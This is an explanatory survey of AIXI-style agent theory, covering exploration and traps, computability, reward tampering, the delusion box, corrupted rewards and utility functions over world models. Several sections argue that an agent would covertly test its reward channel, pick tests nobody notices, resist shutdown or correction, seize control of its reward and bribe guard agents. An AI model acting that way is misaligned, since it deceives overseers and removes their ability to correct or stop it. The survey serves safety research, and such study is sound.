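AIXI's decisions depend on its prior because it explores too little, so one remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The aim is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from its current position goes to zero with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Because both definitions compare the agent only with what is possible from its current position, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as it still can.

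Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI doesn't meet even the weak standard. Other agents do. Cohen and colleagues describe three:

- A Thompson sampling agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if it acts on each hypothesis it draws for a longer interval than the last.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls over time. It is also weakly asymptotically optimal.
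- Inq explores with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts geometrically.

Simpler exploration methods aren't enough, because an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about a feature of its environment that appears at ever longer intervals.

Cohen and colleagues then proved that an agent that explores this much in a dangerous world ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a certain number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. With a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any such event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability one. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable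 to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this inability as incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself would have very little control over anything.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action only finitely many times. Then some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must therefore try every computable policy, in every recurring situation, infinitely often. If each try of a dangerous policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.00005.

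The theorem assumes that the agent can't already get close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that could would have no reason to keep exploring. The three agents above have the problem even without this assumption, because they try everything anyway. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens or it stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities for it become rare. The theorem doesn't establish how soon any of this happens.

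One of the paper's authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. They propose letting a mentor explore in the agent's place, which guarantees only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

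Much of the theory of learning from rewards avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

### How far AIXI is from a computer program

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal computer. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. A second program could then use it to create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the first program predicts, and 1 forever after it first deviates. In this environment, the reward AIXI expects from its own policy falls towards 0. But the environment is computable and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its starting weight, w. The reward AIXI expects from deviating is therefore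 always at least w, so it must eventually prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Computers can approximate some quantities that they can't compute. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and Hutter argue that any useful ideal of an agent should be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer can't approximate anything beyond that.

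AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not computable. One reason is that there may be no way to find out whether two actions have exactly the same value. This problem disappears if the agent can settle for any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other part comes from the original formula for an infinite horizon, which counts only rewards in futures that never end. Some hypotheses in the mixture assign a positive probability to the percepts stopping. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then no reward forever. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. If the formula instead counts every reward the agent receives, the agent chooses the first. This version is also easier to compute.

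| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original formula | two levels above | one level above |
| AIXI with discounting, counting every reward | one level above | limit-computable |
| Agent that knows a computable environment | limit-computable | computable |

The entries are upper bounds. "One level above" means that a program could converge to the right action if it could look up whether any ordinary program halts. "Two levels above" means that it could do so if it could also look up whether any program that uses the first kind of lookup halts.

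Extra exploration doesn't have to make an agent harder to compute. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal. None of these results bounds how long a good approximation takes, so they don't bring the agents close to practical use.

### What a safety argument has to assume about the prior

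The only guarantees about AIXI's behaviour that hold for all universal priors are trivial ones that any policy would meet. A proof that AIXI always seizes control of its reward would have to exclude the dogmatic prior for doing nothing, and a proof that it is harmless would have to exclude the dogmatic priors for harmful policies. Anyone arguing about what AIXI would do therefore has to specify which priors the argument covers, or assume that the agent has already learned the consequences of its main options.

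Designers could use a dogmatic prior on purpose, to hold the agent to a policy they trust. AIXI would follow the policy for as long as it expected more than ε from doing so. But the designers would first have to specify a safe action for every possible history, and an agent that only carries out those actions doesn't need to plan. The prior also stops holding the agent to the policy once the policy's expected value falls below ε, because the agent then has little to lose and may do something else. Pessimistic agents, covered in a later section, are cautious about unfamiliar actions but leave more to the planner.

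## What goes wrong when the agent's goal is a reward signal?

AIXI maximizes the sum of its rewards, and its equation doesn't specify where they come from. People intend a reward to show that they like what the agent has done, but the agent receives only a number. It may find that the surest way to keep that number high is to take control of whatever supplies it. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares it to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner stimulated the pleasure center of rats' brains through an electrode.

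In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people reward an AI by pressing a button, and they intend it to earn the reward only by putting a real apricot on a plate. But a capable agent could also change what the button does or take over the channel that carries the reward. The encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early version of this argument about AIXI. He expected AIXI to find ways to control its reward channel, which would prevent its users from training it through that channel.

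### Two hypotheses about the reward

AIXI learns how its reward depends on its actions by weighing programs, as it learns everything else. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations, and find that it can never distinguish the message it receives from what the message is about. Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

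Suppose we have a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so a badly chosen measure can't be the cause of any problems that follow. We point a camera at the box, and a computer reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. We couldn't just tell AIXI to improve the world instead, because it would receive the instruction as one more observation and go on maximizing reward.

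Two hypotheses now fit everything the agent has seen. The world hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the channel hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change.

We would like the agent to settle on the world hypothesis. Maximizing the reward would then mean improving the world, though Cohen notes that the agent might still seek power to do so. But the computer does set the reward to whatever the camera sees, so the channel hypothesis is accurate and no observation can refute it.

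The channel hypothesis may not need a much longer program either. An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers, and a program that already models the camera needs little extra code to read the reward from it.

### Is it worth finding out?

The agent could test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 at every step. Holding up a sheet marked "1" earns 1 if the channel hypothesis is true. If the world hypothesis is true, it earns 0.7, because the world does slightly less well while the agent is busy with the paper.

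With 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 800 under both hypotheses. An agent that tests once and then does whatever pays better earns 1,000 under the channel hypothesis and 0.7 + 999 · 0.8 = 799.9 under the world hypothesis. If p is the probability of the channel hypothesis, the expected total is

1,000p + 799.9(1 − p) = 799.9 + 200.1p

which is more than 800 when p is above 0.1/200.1, or 1/2001. The agent risks losing 0.1 for a chance of gaining 200, so it should run the test even if it thinks the channel hypothesis very unlikely.

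With m steps left, the threshold is 1/(2m + 1). Suppose these are the only two hypotheses, and the channel hypothesis needs a program b bits longer than the world hypothesis does. Its odds are then 1 to 2^b, and the test is worthwhile when m is greater than 2^(b−1).

| Extra bits for the channel hypothesis | Steps needed | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 second |
| 10 | more than 512 | about 9 minutes |
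| 20 | more than 524,288 | about 6 days |
| 100 | more than 6 × 10²⁹ | far longer than the age of the universe |

The calculation ignores the chance that the box's owners notice the test and switch the agent off for good. If that chance is 1% and 1,000 steps are left, the threshold rises from 1/2001 to about 4%. If it is much above 20%, the test isn't worthwhile even for an agent that is sure of the channel hypothesis. The agent therefore has a reason to look for tests that nobody will notice.

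### From testing the channel to defending it

Cohen's account of the full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes the value of information into account.
3. Its prior does not make the world hypothesis far more plausible than the channel hypothesis.
4. Experiments that could tell the two apart are cheap.
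5. The agent's possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test. The last two are about what the agent does with the result.

Suppose the paper trick works and 999 steps remain. If the agent keeps the paper in place, people will object. Even a 1% chance per step that they shut it down would reduce its expected total reward to about 100, compared with 799 for honest work. But if it first makes sure nobody can stop it, it gets 999. So an agent that has learned how to tamper has good reason to keep working honestly until it can defend the reward channel against people.

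An interviewer suggested that the agent might do something less dramatic, such as changing a value in its own memory so the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because people could still switch off the computer the next day. The agent would have to secure the memory cell just as it would have to secure the camera.

Cohen's agent would never stop trying to make its reward more secure. It would act even to cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for instance by building a defence against comets. It has no reason to save energy unless saving it increases the reward. People need some of that energy to grow food. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete them for it.

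### Where the argument can fail

The first two assumptions are true of AIXI by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and maximizes expected reward. They are more doubtful for other agents. Alex Turner argues that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, and Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't plan in the way the argument requires.

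The argument depends most on the assumption about the prior, which doesn't hold everywhere. Cohen's counterexample is an agent that plays chess. "I get a reward for winning" is a far shorter hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a program there that decides who has won. If the difference is 100 bits, the agent will never run long enough for a test between the two hypotheses to be worthwhile. An agent that works among people and machines needs most of that description anyway, so we can't rely on a difference in length to keep it from testing.

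Designers could try to make the channel hypothesis less plausible. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. If people signal this with a button, the channel hypothesis can still fit the data by adding a short exception, "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Cohen thinks that enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis too implausible to be worth testing, and would like someone to study this. A designer could also choose a prior that heavily penalizes channel hypotheses, but would then have to recognize and penalize every program that locates the reward in the camera, the wire or the memory cell that carries it.

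An agent that cares only about the near future has less reason to experiment. With one step left, the test would be worthwhile only if the channel hypothesis had a probability above 1/3. Cohen expects an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward to be fairly safe, since it is hard to take over the world in an hour. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, designers would have to consider how long that takes, rather than how long a takeover takes.

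The assumptions about power are the hardest to assess, because no equation determines whether a plan for taking control exists. An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. The interviewers also asked whether several equally capable agents might keep one another in check. Cohen expects them to cooperate, because a defence against comets, for example, would protect all their rewards. If people appointed weaker agents as guards, a stronger agent could offer them maximum reward forever not to interfere. This argument depends on the guards also maximizing reward. Another approach tries to make a takeover impossible by sealing the agent and its operator in a room.

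### The delusion box

Agents without a reward can have this problem too. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives four AIXI-style agents a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the world, and the agent perceives the output. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

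| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the hypotheses it rules out by some future step | Not consistently |

A reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI programs the delusion box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent gets the full reward when there is no box. The agent will use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.8, that is 5/6. This is much higher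 than 1/2001 because Ring and Orseau assume the worst possible payoff for an agent that is wrong about the box. A test that the agent can abandon after one step would be worth making much earlier.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward, but it recognizes success from its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of that success. If a sequence of three observations counts as success and the honest route takes ten steps, faking the sequence is better whenever P is above 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box show something simple, such as a row of zeros, which it can then predict correctly forever. Both agents have to replace their real observations, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and still see everything else.

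The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. If it programs the box to show a row of zeros, it learns nothing about the world beyond the box by seeing them. It learns more by leaving the box alone and experimenting on the world.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and the one about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows its environment. They still conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But avoiding self-deception doesn't make an agent safe, and one that values only knowledge has no reason to avoid experiments that harm people. Its measure of knowledge is also odd, because watching coin tosses scores well when every toss rules out the programs that predicted the other side.

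In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward then only has to protect the code that makes it do so. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the environment might replace the reinforcement-learning agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show 0. An optimal agent gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Cohen's argument reaches a similar conclusion, that the agent will devote itself to defending its supply of reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs the code to choose good experiments, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

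### Learning from a corrupt reward

One could keep the reward signal but have the agent treat it as possibly false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state of the world a true reward, an observed reward, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. The model covers both deliberate tampering and accidents. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

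Without further assumptions, the agent can't learn the true reward. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of 90 over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but for all it knows, the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

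Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the gap between the true reward a policy earns and what an agent that knew the world from the start would earn. They prove that if any rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. So an agent needs to know something about how the corruption works.

They therefore assume that designers can guarantee some safe states, such as a laboratory where the sensors are known to work, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. They also make the world easy by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay where it is, and that good states are common. Even so, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the true reward can have close to the highest possible regret.

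Everitt and colleagues find two partial remedies. One, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning, is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, stories about people in showers give the robot evidence about showers without relying on its wet sensor. This works only if the fault doesn't also corrupt the other sources.

The other remedy is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose there are 1,000 risky states, of which at most four are corrupt, and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may choose a corrupt one whose true reward is 0. If it instead picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and then stays there, the chance that its state is corrupt is at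 most 4%. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.96 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86 per step.

That depends on corrupt states being rare, which they may be if the cause is a faulty sensor. But an agent that can hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera can do so in nearly every situation, and then most of the states that appear to give high reward may be corrupt. The model also has no traps and a finite number of states that the agent can revisit. But AIXI never sees the same history twice, and its hypotheses include worlds with traps.

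### Planning with the current reward function

In many real systems, a program inside the computer calculates the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot's program gives a reward of 0.8 for every step on which the floor is clean. The robot could rewrite the program to give 1 whatever happens, and then stop cleaning. With 1,000 steps left, cleaning would yield a total reward of 800 and rewriting the program would yield nearly 1,000, so an ordinary reward maximizer rewrites the program.

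Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a principle called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for "reward function". The agent still predicts what would happen if it rewrote the program, but it scores that future with the program it has now. Write Rₖ for the reward function in use at step k, R₀ for the present one and sₖ for the predicted state of the world. The two ways of scoring a plan are

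ordinary planning: expected sum of Rₖ(sₖ)

planning with the current function: expected sum of R₀(sₖ)

If the robot rewrites the program and stops cleaning, the floor gets dirty, and the present program scores a dirty floor at 0. The robot expects 800 from cleaning and almost nothing from tampering, so it cleans.

To plan like this, the agent needs a reward function that it can run on futures it imagines. AIXI has no such function, because it receives rewards as bare numbers and has to guess what produces them. The designers would have to supply one, and it would have to be good from the start, because the agent will use it to judge every future, including those in which people want to correct a mistake in the function. That can give the agent a reason to resist the correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that people often train reward functions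 from human feedback because good ones are hard to write by hand. An agent could then tamper with the feedback instead of the program that computes the reward.

The principle also protects only the function, not its inputs. If the robot's reward program scores the floor from a camera image, a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens will still earn 0.8 at every step. To rule that out, the function would have to score the floor itself, as represented in the agent's model, so the result would depend on the model's accuracy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this condition because an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

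## Can a utility function take the place of the reward?

Designers can replace AIXI's reward with a utility function, a fixed rule that gives every possible future a score. Under mild conditions, the agent still has a best action. This removes the reward channel that the agent could otherwise seize. But if the rule scores what the agent observes, the agent can get a high score by producing false observations. Nobody knows how to write a rule that scores the world itself, because AIXI's knowledge of the world consists of arbitrary computer programs.

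### Changing the equation

The original equation scores each imagined future with the bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ]. The blog post *Universal agents and utility functions* proposed putting a function u of the complete history in its place:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI is the special case in which the utility function u adds up the rewards in the history. In general, percepts don't need to contain a reward, because the agent has u from the start and can apply it to any future it considers.

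Alex Mennen replied that such an agent still cares only about what it can see. As Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, points out, u can penalize actions that look like tampering because it takes the agent's actions into account, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of forbidden actions. Mennen therefore moved the score inside the sum over programs:

… Σ(eₘ) Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) u(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

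A program and a full list of actions determine everything that happens in the hypothetical world the program describes. So the utility function u can run the program and score events that the agent never observes.

The cleaning robot from the last section could put a photograph of a clean floor in front of its lens instead of cleaning. A function of the images alone scores both plans at 1. Suppose u instead depends on whether the floor is clean in each program. Among the programs that fit a future with the photograph in place, suppose the floor is dirty in 95%, by weight, and somebody else has cleaned it in the other 5%. Using the photograph then has an expected utility of 0.05. If cleaning succeeds nine times out of ten, its expected utility is 0.9, so the robot cleans.

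If we average u(q, a₁…aₘ) over all the programs that fit a history, we get a number that depends only on the history. An agent with these averages as its history-based utility function would act exactly like Mennen's agent. Mennen's version therefore doesn't allow any new behaviour, but it lets the designers describe what should happen in the world, and the agent works out which histories make that likely.

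Mennen also noticed that an agent with an unlimited lifetime may have no best policy. The same problem arises with Wyeth and Hutter's button, where waiting one more step is always better, and requiring the utility function to be continuous solves it in both cases. For any margin, there is then a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than that margin. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act up to that step, so one of them is best to within the margin. As the margin shrinks, some sequence of these near-best policies converges to an optimal one.

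If the function isn't continuous, Mennen suggests that the agent pick a policy at the first step whose score is within a small distance ε of the best attainable, and never reconsider. In the button example, an agent with ε = 0.001 would press at some step after the thousandth.

### Scoring a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had proposed a similar idea in a more practical form. Bill Hibbard wanted an agent that would not use Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and he started from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. His judgement comes from his mental model of the kitchen, though he built that model from observations. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

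Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment, which is the single most probable program given its history rather than the whole mixture. It then scores the model's internal states. If z is a possible sequence of internal states of the model q, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

In Hibbard's first example, the world has three hidden bits that follow a repeating pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can see two of the bits, or use a delusion box to replace both with whatever it likes. It scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third bit, which is always a copy of the previous value of one of the visible ones. The agent therefore guesses right every time if it keeps looking. If it uses the box, it has to continue the pattern from memory and misses the errors, so after 100 steps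 its guess would be right only about 66% of the time. False observations don't change the third bit, so the agent gains nothing from the box, and Hibbard proves that the agent won't use it.

He acknowledges that two examples aren't a proof for agents in general. The first example also depends on the 1% chance of error. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to look and would have no reason to avoid the box.

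A bigger limitation is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write a description and let the agent find the part of the model that fits it. In the example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which could match no variable or several. For the real world, he imagines a function that equals 1 when "John Smith is healthy", with text, images and recordings to identify John Smith. He assumes a matching algorithm exists but doesn't provide one. If the algorithm finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case one turns up later.

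Hibbard kept the approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which explains that the function has to take the whole history at every step because each new observation can change the model, so an agent may revise its score for something that happened long ago. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state of the world and not on the delusion.

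### Hypotheses that stop predicting

All these proposals need a score for a complete history, but some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of one. No algorithm can weed out all of these, which is why the mixture is only a semimeasure. The probability missing from its forecast of the next percept is the semimeasure loss:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a)

With rewards, the usual formula implicitly determines how to treat the missing probability, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the total. With a general utility function, the designers have to decide what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations.

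The first is that the interaction may end, which one can think of as the agent's death. The designers must then also give a score to every history that ends. The second is ignorance. Some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent doesn't know what will happen in the cases they covered. It then considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does, and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. The result is the Choquet integral, which for a utility function that is never negative is

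Choquet value = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ξ(u ≥ b) db

where ξ(u ≥ b) is the probability that the mixture gives to a utility of at least b.

Suppose an action leads to a utility of 0.8 with probability 0.9, the remaining 0.1 of the probability is missing, and the lowest utility still possible is 0.3. The probability that the utility is at least b is then 1 for b up to 0.3, 0.9 for b between 0.3 and 0.8, and 0 above that. Integrating over b gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Assigning the missing probability to the lowest possible utility gives the same result: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

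| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Death, with a score of 0 | 0.72 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.75 |
| Rescale the remaining probability to 1 | 0.80 |
| Death, with a score of 1 | 0.82 |

If a second action were certain to give 0.77, the agent would prefer it under the first two treatments and reject it under the others.

For ordinary discounted rewards, the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as ending.

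If 0 is not a possible reward, the two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if ending means no more reward. But an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know replaces ending with the worst continuation it considers, which still gives 1 at every step. It therefore values always taking action 2 at 4/3 and prefers the dangerous action.

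If u is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never fall, then assuming the worst lets a program approximate the Choquet value in the same way. While the program runs, a hypothesis that seems to have stopped may print another percept. When it does, some probability moves from the worst case to a case that is at least as good, so the estimate cannot fall. Under the death interpretation with negative rewards, another percept can lower the total, so this argument fails. The practical gain is small because Leike and Hutter's limit-computable approximation of AIXI needs only a weaker property.

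Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. For example, a program that models a robot falling off a cliff might stop printing when the robot hits the ground, but it could just as well print black images forever. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that a well-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. In a post about the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs. He adds that he doesn't expect a utility function that is both safe and useful to be easy to write down.

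### An agent that prefers to end

If an agent's end always counts as zero, a seemingly harmless change can reverse the agent's behavior. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point at which it stops receiving percepts and so can no longer act. The paper proves that, for a reward-maximizing agent, death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0.

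Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and has ten steps left. Surviving is worth 5 and ending is worth 0, so it prefers to survive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, surviving is worth −5 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to end.

| Rewards | Surviving ten steps | Ending now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per step, nothing after the end | 5 | 0 |
| −0.5 per step, nothing after the end | −5 | 0 |
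| −0.5 per step, −1 per step after the end | −5 | −10 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which plan the agent prefers, because it lowers the value of every plan by the same amount. Here it lowers the value only of plans in which the agent keeps receiving rewards. If the designers add an explicit death state and subtract the constant from its reward too, as in the last row, the agent again prefers to survive.

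Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and has an action certain to end the agent at once. They prove that it takes such an action if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if no rewards are negative and some alternative has a positive value. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether the agent ends itself. A utility function that scores finished and unfinished histories together doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves every comparison the same. The designers then have to deliberately choose a score for ending, instead of letting the range of the rewards determine it.

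An agent that has to learn about its environment has a further problem, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of dying at every step, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis over one that is identical except that it has no danger. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds by 0.9. After 21 steps, it considers the safe hypothesis more likely, even though the danger hasn't changed and only about 11% of such agents would have survived that long. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is.

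This applies only to the actions the agent takes. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about the cliff, so it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire. An agent designed to prefer its own death would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became a threat to people. They call the proposal tentative because such an agent would itself be dangerous, and its designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. I would add that the agent has no reason to avoid destroying other things in the process.

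### Finding diamonds inside a program

Once the score for ending is settled, the designers still have to write the rest of the utility function. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, shows how hard this is even for a simple goal by posing the problem of specifying a program that, given vast computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Physics appears to define diamond exactly, so nobody has to put human values into words. The program should add up the time each carbon atom (any nucleus with six protons) spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

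Even this definition needed a correction. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted a version that specified three neighbouring carbon atoms instead of four, and asked whether that was right. Carbon atoms in graphite have three such neighbours, so an agent with that definition would have had good reason to make graphite.

Yudkowsky also describes an easier version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer. Its computer lies outside the world it acts on, as AIXI's does, and no other agents are trying to predict it. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is locating the diamonds in the agent's hypotheses. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about.

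*Ontology identification*, an article from the encyclopedia Arbital, explains why the difficulty remains. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. AIXI accepts any program that prints the right percepts, whatever goes on inside it. We know what the output means because it has to match the data from the agent's webcam. The program may also contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but we don't know what format that model is in or how to read the number of diamonds from it.

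In the article's extreme case, a program might predict the webcam by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count the diamonds in our world, u would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and look for something like the concept of a diamond. Even then, it would get a count only if somebody there had already counted our diamonds.

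Mennen's u(q, a₁…aₘ) is mathematically well defined, since it can be any function of programs and actions. But to choose one that counts diamonds, the designers would need a way to count them that works for every program in the mixture. Scoring pictures of diamonds would be much easier, but an agent with that goal could build a machine to take over its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

Even a perfect method for reading programs might not be enough, because AIXI selects its programs only for how well they predict percepts. Suppose two programs print the same percepts whatever the agent does, but only one also computes a distant planet full of diamonds. No observation can change their relative weights, so the number of diamonds the agent expects there will always depend on its prior. And if the world is too complicated for any program to simulate in full, u can only score simplified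 worlds that predict the webcam well.

### When the agent discovers new physics

The designers could instead fix the ontology in advance. *Ontology identification* describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function then only has to count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6.

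This would work in a universe of classical atoms, but ours follows quantum mechanics and its atoms have parts. None of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses represents our universe directly. The simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The diamonds in our world would then be only data inside the simulation, with no value to the agent. The agent would try to make diamonds outside the computer, and it's unclear what that would lead it to do in our world.

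Since physicists now know about quantum mechanics, designers wouldn't make this particular mistake. But our current picture of matter is less than a century old, and a later discovery could cause the same problem. A practical agent would probably run into the problem much sooner, without any new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

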